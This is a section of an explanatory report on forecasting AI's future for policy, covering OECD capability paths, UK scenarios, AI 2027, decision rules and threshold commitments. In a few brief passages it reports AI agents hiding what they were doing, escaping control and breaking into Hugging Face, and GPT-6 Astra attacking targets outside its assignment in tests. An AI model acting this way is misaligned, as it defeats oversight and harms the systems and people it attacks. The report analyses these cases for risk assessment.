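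The 2026 update treats job losses and AI adoption as separate uncertainties, because firms could use AI everywhere and still keep their staff. It now has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The five scenarios cover only five of these, and they weren't chosen for being probable. Serious job losses occur in three of the five, but that doesn't mean they have a 60% probability.

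The Government Office for Science leaves users to decide what to monitor for early signs that the world is moving towards one of these futures. A good early sign is much more likely in one future than in another. If a sign has an 80% chance of appearing in one future and a 20% chance in another, seeing it multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by four.

### The OECD's four paths

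*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four paths that differ only in the speed of progress. It uses evidence up to October 2025 and compares each path with the history of another technology.

| Path | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | What people still do | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
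| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Write detailed instructions, supply background and check the work | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Define each task and review important decisions | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Set the direction and the limits | The doubling of computer chips' power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | Collaborate where necessary | The falling cost of reading DNA |

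The task lengths are calculated from a METR time horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months. On the first path, the horizon doubles once more and stops. On the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before; on the third, the pace stays constant; and on the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The days in the table are 24 hours long, since the third path's eight doublings bring 137 minutes to about 585 hours. That is more than 14 working weeks, but a reader could easily take the table's "24 days" to mean working days, or about five weeks.

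The fourth path is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. If each doubling took 30% less time, AI would reach the abilities on this path in 2027 instead of 2030. With 3% less time, it would reach them in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each path. Progress could stall if making models larger stops improving them and reinforcement learning fails to help outside mathematics and coding. But from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so at least some further improvement is likely. Progress could accelerate because AI already helps write the software behind new models, but a shortage of electricity or computing power for experiments could cancel the benefit.

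The experts consulted for the paper mostly expected outcomes between slower and continued progress, but they thought a wide range was plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. The paper therefore gives no probabilities. It also describes variations in which abilities improve unevenly. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but cannot retain what they learn on the job.

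### The UK's five futures

The British scenarios cover much more than capability. A high score means more of what is being scored, so a 5 is good on security but bad on job losses.

| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
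| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models almost as good as the best, and attackers use them faster than defenders can respond. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability score, but in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs. An official who planned only from capability forecasts would miss both differences.

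The OECD's stalled path has no British counterpart, because even the lowest British capability score describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The other three OECD paths correspond roughly to British capability scores of 1, 3 and 5. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. According to the OECD's web page, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

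The British set also has a gap, because none of its five scenarios combines continued progress at the present rate with poor control over AI systems. Both scenarios with a capability score of 3 have good security, and the only one with a score of 5 has the worst security. The Hugging Face breach looked more like the missing combination than like any of the five scenarios, so a department that worries about such breaches should write a sixth.

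### What the 2026 evidence supports

On software tasks, AI has already exceeded the OECD's stalled path. METR estimated that the best model in February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, could complete tasks of about 12 hours, three times the length that path reaches in 2030. GPT-6 Astra was later reported to finish tasks of about a working week, close to the 48 hours that the slower path reaches in mid-2030. On the OECD's formula, even the accelerating path gives only about 7 hours for September 2026. The differences are large, though the comparisons are loose because METR has changed its tasks since the OECD made its calculation.

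However, this evidence only rules out a level of ability and doesn't show how progress will continue. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Software is also only one kind of work. The models' failure to design useful AI evaluations for METR fits a version of the stalled path called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which systems improve at coding and mathematics but little else. The best evidence for the accelerating path is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, but that finding covers only one company over one year.

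Capability data are even less help in judging the British scenarios. In both of the slow ones, progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't count against them. Large, sudden workforce changes begin in 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Other kinds of evidence are more useful. The signs in the last column are suggestions based on how the scenarios differ.

| Scenario | 2026 evidence that fits it | Early sign to watch for |
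|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many firms use AI with little reported effect on total employment | Doubling times lengthen for several kinds of task while spending on training keeps rising |
| Open Frontier | Open models are only about six months behind closed ones | The gap shrinks to weeks, and attackers exploit flaws faster than companies repair them |
| Augmented Growth | Employment in the most exposed US occupations has grown slightly across all ages | Firms in exposed occupations hire more beginners again, and allied governments adopt common safety standards |
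| Transformation Economy | Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind | The gap reaches workers in their thirties, and two companies take nearly the whole market |
| Take-Off | Research at Anthropic has sped up, and OpenAI's agents hid what they were doing | Outsiders confirm a speed-up at several developers, and systems in ordinary use conceal their aims |

Some evidence fits several scenarios. Agents that coordinate and escape control appear in both Open Frontier and Take-Off, so the Hugging Face breach makes both more plausible but doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios.

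Departments can use the scenarios to work backwards from a desirable future to the steps that lead there, try a policy in each future to see where it fails, or add a shock, such as the failure of a safety test that everyone relied on. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the last three scenarios. That made its work more manageable, but a hospital plan that depends on very capable AI also needs a test against Slow Burn, in which the technology arrives late and patients distrust it.

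A set of scenarios is no longer useful when events fall outside all of them, as has nearly happened with the OECD's figures for software. If a policy succeeds in every scenario, the scenarios are usually too mild or too similar.

### One detailed path: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, instead tells a single story with dates. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up the company's research. OpenBrain fully automates coding in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year.

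Lifland defends the scenario's detail in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through a specific story produces definite hypotheses, which can be valuable even if that story is unlikely. The scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

Definite claims also let other people check them. In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for the previous year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and considered most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The details varied a lot:

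- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the group expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind it, while the real American leaders were at most about two months apart.

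The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. It sorted the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group prefers the lower figure because it thinks computing power is a weaker measure of how capable AI has become. That is reasonable, but a critic who weighted the predictions equally could fairly report that progress was close to schedule.

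Some of the grades also reflect changes in the forecasters' estimates. One of them explains in a reply at Second Thoughts that the grade for how much AI speeds up research is low mostly because the group now thinks the starting value was lower. Progress on METR's time horizon was well behind schedule, at 0.66 times the predicted pace, when compared with the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. It was about on schedule, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, when compared with a typical curve from the group's model.

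At 65% of the story's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly, which shifts the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. It has since changed its method again, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses developers' revenue and the speed-up of research to help estimate how much computing power is needed before AI can automate coding.

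Using a single figure for pace means assuming that events will follow the scenario's path, only faster or slower. Revenue and test scores in 2025 would have looked much the same even if AI research were later to hit a barrier, so accurate predictions for 2025 give limited support to the scenario's predictions for 2027. The group doubted that the evidence available by the end of 2026 would settle whether the rapid phase will begin in 2027.

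### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true as told, as the forecasts about a Soviet invasion of Poland showed. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

*AI 2027* can seem likelier than it is because each step follows naturally from the one before. Lifland rightly distinguishes a valuable story from a likely one, but readers who remember the story may forget the distinction. The title adds to the problem. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

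An assessor can reduce the effect by separating the claims a decision depends on from the rest. A government deciding whether to protect AI models from theft needs to know how likely a foreign state is to try to steal one, but not the month, the name of the company or what happens afterwards. Reading several equally detailed stories also helps, because a reader who finds five incompatible futures convincing learns that finding a story convincing is weak evidence that it will happen.

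### Three decision rules and one invented table

Scenarios show what might happen under each policy, but they are not enough to decide which policy to adopt. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing, and these can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on the outcome of each policy in each scenario.

In the example below, a government can either wait for clear evidence of harm before it regulates AI or require safeguards now. The payoffs, which are invented, are the net gain to society in billions of dollars on each of the OECD's paths.

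| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 12 | 10 | −60 |
| Safeguards now | 4 | 7 | 9 | −10 |

Expected value multiplies each payoff by the probability of its path and adds the results. With probabilities of 20%, 40%, 35% and 5%, waiting is worth $7.3 billion and safeguards $6.25 billion, so by this measure the government should wait. But if the chance of acceleration rises from 5% to above about 7%, with the other paths in the same proportions, safeguards have the higher expected value. That difference of about two percentage points is far smaller than the usual disagreement among experts.

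Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. A policy's regret on each path is the best payoff available on that path minus the policy's own payoff. The regrets are 0, 0, 0 and 50 for waiting, and 6, 5, 1 and 0 for safeguards. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is safeguards, with a largest regret of 6.

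The rule gives the same answer whether the chance of acceleration is 50% or one in a million, which many people find unreasonable. The answer also depends on which paths someone chose to list. For example, without the last column, waiting would have no regret.

Robust decision making comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes, the RAND researchers who defined deep uncertainty. Analysts who use it look for a policy that does acceptably well under many assumptions, even if it is seldom the best. They use a computer to test a policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and find the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.

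The analysts must first decide what "acceptable" means. If it means a gain of at least $5 billion, waiting succeeds on three paths and safeguards on two. If it means no loss above $20 billion, safeguards succeed on all four paths and waiting on three. The choice between these standards depends on how much a society cares about avoiding disasters compared with making ordinary gains, so neither is more scientific.

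Both policies have a weakness, so the next step is to design a better one. The government could wait but prepare safeguards that take effect if progress accelerates. Preparation costs $1 billion on every path, so the payoffs on the first three are $9 billion, $11 billion and $9 billion. On the last path, a late start makes the payoff −$15 billion. This policy has the highest expected value, $8.6 billion, and the smallest maximum regret, $5 billion. It also meets each of the two standards on at least as many paths as either original policy.

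The third policy's advantage depends on the trigger working. If nobody notices the acceleration in time, the payoff on the last path is −61. With the same probabilities as before, the third policy has a higher expected value than waiting if the trigger works more than about 43% of the time. For the policy's maximum regret to match that of safeguards, using the average payoff on the last path, the trigger must work about 98% of the time. A government that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome therefore needs a far more reliable warning system.

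The payoffs may be as uncertain as the probabilities. If waiting cost $20 billion on the accelerating path instead of $60 billion, its largest regret would fall to $10 billion, which is still more than the largest regret for safeguards. Safeguards would have the higher expected value only if the chance of acceleration were above about 27%. An assessor should publish a range of payoffs and state which values would change the choice.

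### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Early rules may be useless or harmful and can be hard to remove, while late rules may come after a disaster they could have prevented. Research cannot always resolve the dilemma in time. For example, by the time the results of the laboratory trial of novices were available, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

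Two groups of researchers have disagreed about what governments should do in the meantime. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. They worry that laws based on speculation may address the wrong dangers. To produce more evidence, governments could encourage developers to test models before release, report harms afterwards and publish more about their safety practices. Governments could also legally protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

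Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors also argue that developers control much of the information about AI, so a lack of evidence partly reflects what companies choose to study and publish. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and discuss AI risks.

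The historical cases are less conclusive than they seem because the danger turned out to be real in both. A fair comparison would include warnings that proved mistaken and what was lost by acting on them. The argument about control of information is stronger. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example of such control.

Both groups want more testing, openness and reporting, so they agree on more than the titles suggest. These measures are useful on all four OECD paths and would make a policy with a trigger more reliable. The groups disagree mainly about whether to impose restrictions, such as a ban on releasing certain models, when the evidence is still weak. Bommasani and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Casper and colleagues worry that nobody could meet that burden in time. Which approach is better depends on how bad the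 harm would be and whether it is reversible.

### Commitments that start at a threshold

A threshold commitment lets a developer or government act on evidence before harm occurs. The developer or government names a dangerous capability, a test for it, and the steps it will take if the test shows that a model has that capability. The parties don't have to agree on when, or whether, AI will reach that point. Someone who expects progress to stall has little reason to object, because they expect the commitment never to apply.

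The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for several kinds of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the "High" level, and at the "Critical" level it also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, "Critical" includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails 30 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Developers have therefore begun to add safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. This shifts the burden of proof to showing that the model has not crossed it.

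Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports such a decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full hacking abilities.

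Expected value can support this kind of caution, since controls that cost $100 million are worth having if they have more than a 1% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. A company may reasonably restrict Astra even if it thinks the model is probably safe. Later results seemed to justify this caution. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, an early version attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model.

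However, the phrase "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a developer needs to state in advance how low the probability must be and how many tests would show it. Without that, the same results could justify restrictions at one company and none at another. The threshold also did not bring stronger controls soon enough to prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, several weeks before the August announcement.

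Developers can also change their own safety commitments. Anthropic had committed to pausing development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

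A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the danger may be no smaller. But competition also makes companies likely to take risks, so the new condition removes the promise when outsiders would most want it. An assessor should therefore not count on a voluntary pause when estimating risk on the accelerating path, where the race is likely to be closest. A law or an agreement that binds all the leading developers would weaken competition as an excuse for not pausing, provided that somebody could check that they complied.

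### Precaution and resilience

Precaution means restricting an activity until there is good reason to think it is safe enough. Resilience means accepting that some harm will occur and trying to limit the damage and recover faster. For example, keeping a model's hacking abilities from the public is precaution, while helping hospitals restore their computers after an attack is resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because it works without a forecast. Backups are useful whether the damage comes from an AI agent, a criminal or a careless employee. They also think that limiting advanced AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, since everyone then depends on those companies' security. Their case is strongest if AI spreads slowly.

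Resilience suits harms that are frequent, limited in size and easy to observe. Banks can learn from each voice-cloning fraud and improve their checks before the next one. Governments can retrain workers or change benefits when employment figures worsen, though these measures help less if job losses come as suddenly as in Transformation Economy. Strictly limiting AI to prevent such harms would mean giving up many benefits to avoid losses that society can absorb.

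Learning from experience works badly when the first case could be the worst or could make recovery impossible. Halving the damage from fraud leaves tolerable losses, but halving the deaths from an engineered pandemic that would have killed 100 million people still leaves 50 million dead. A severe loss of control might leave nobody able to carry out a recovery plan. Precaution makes more sense for these harms, even though their probabilities are the hardest to estimate. It also suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

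A cyberattack on one small firm is a recoverable loss, but an AI system that could disable many power grids at once is a different kind of threat. Delaying the release of such a system helps mainly if defenders repair their software in the meantime. Open models soon catch up, so a developer that withholds a dangerous ability may gain only about six months. If power companies and hospitals have not repaired the flaws by then, the delay will have only postponed the attacks.
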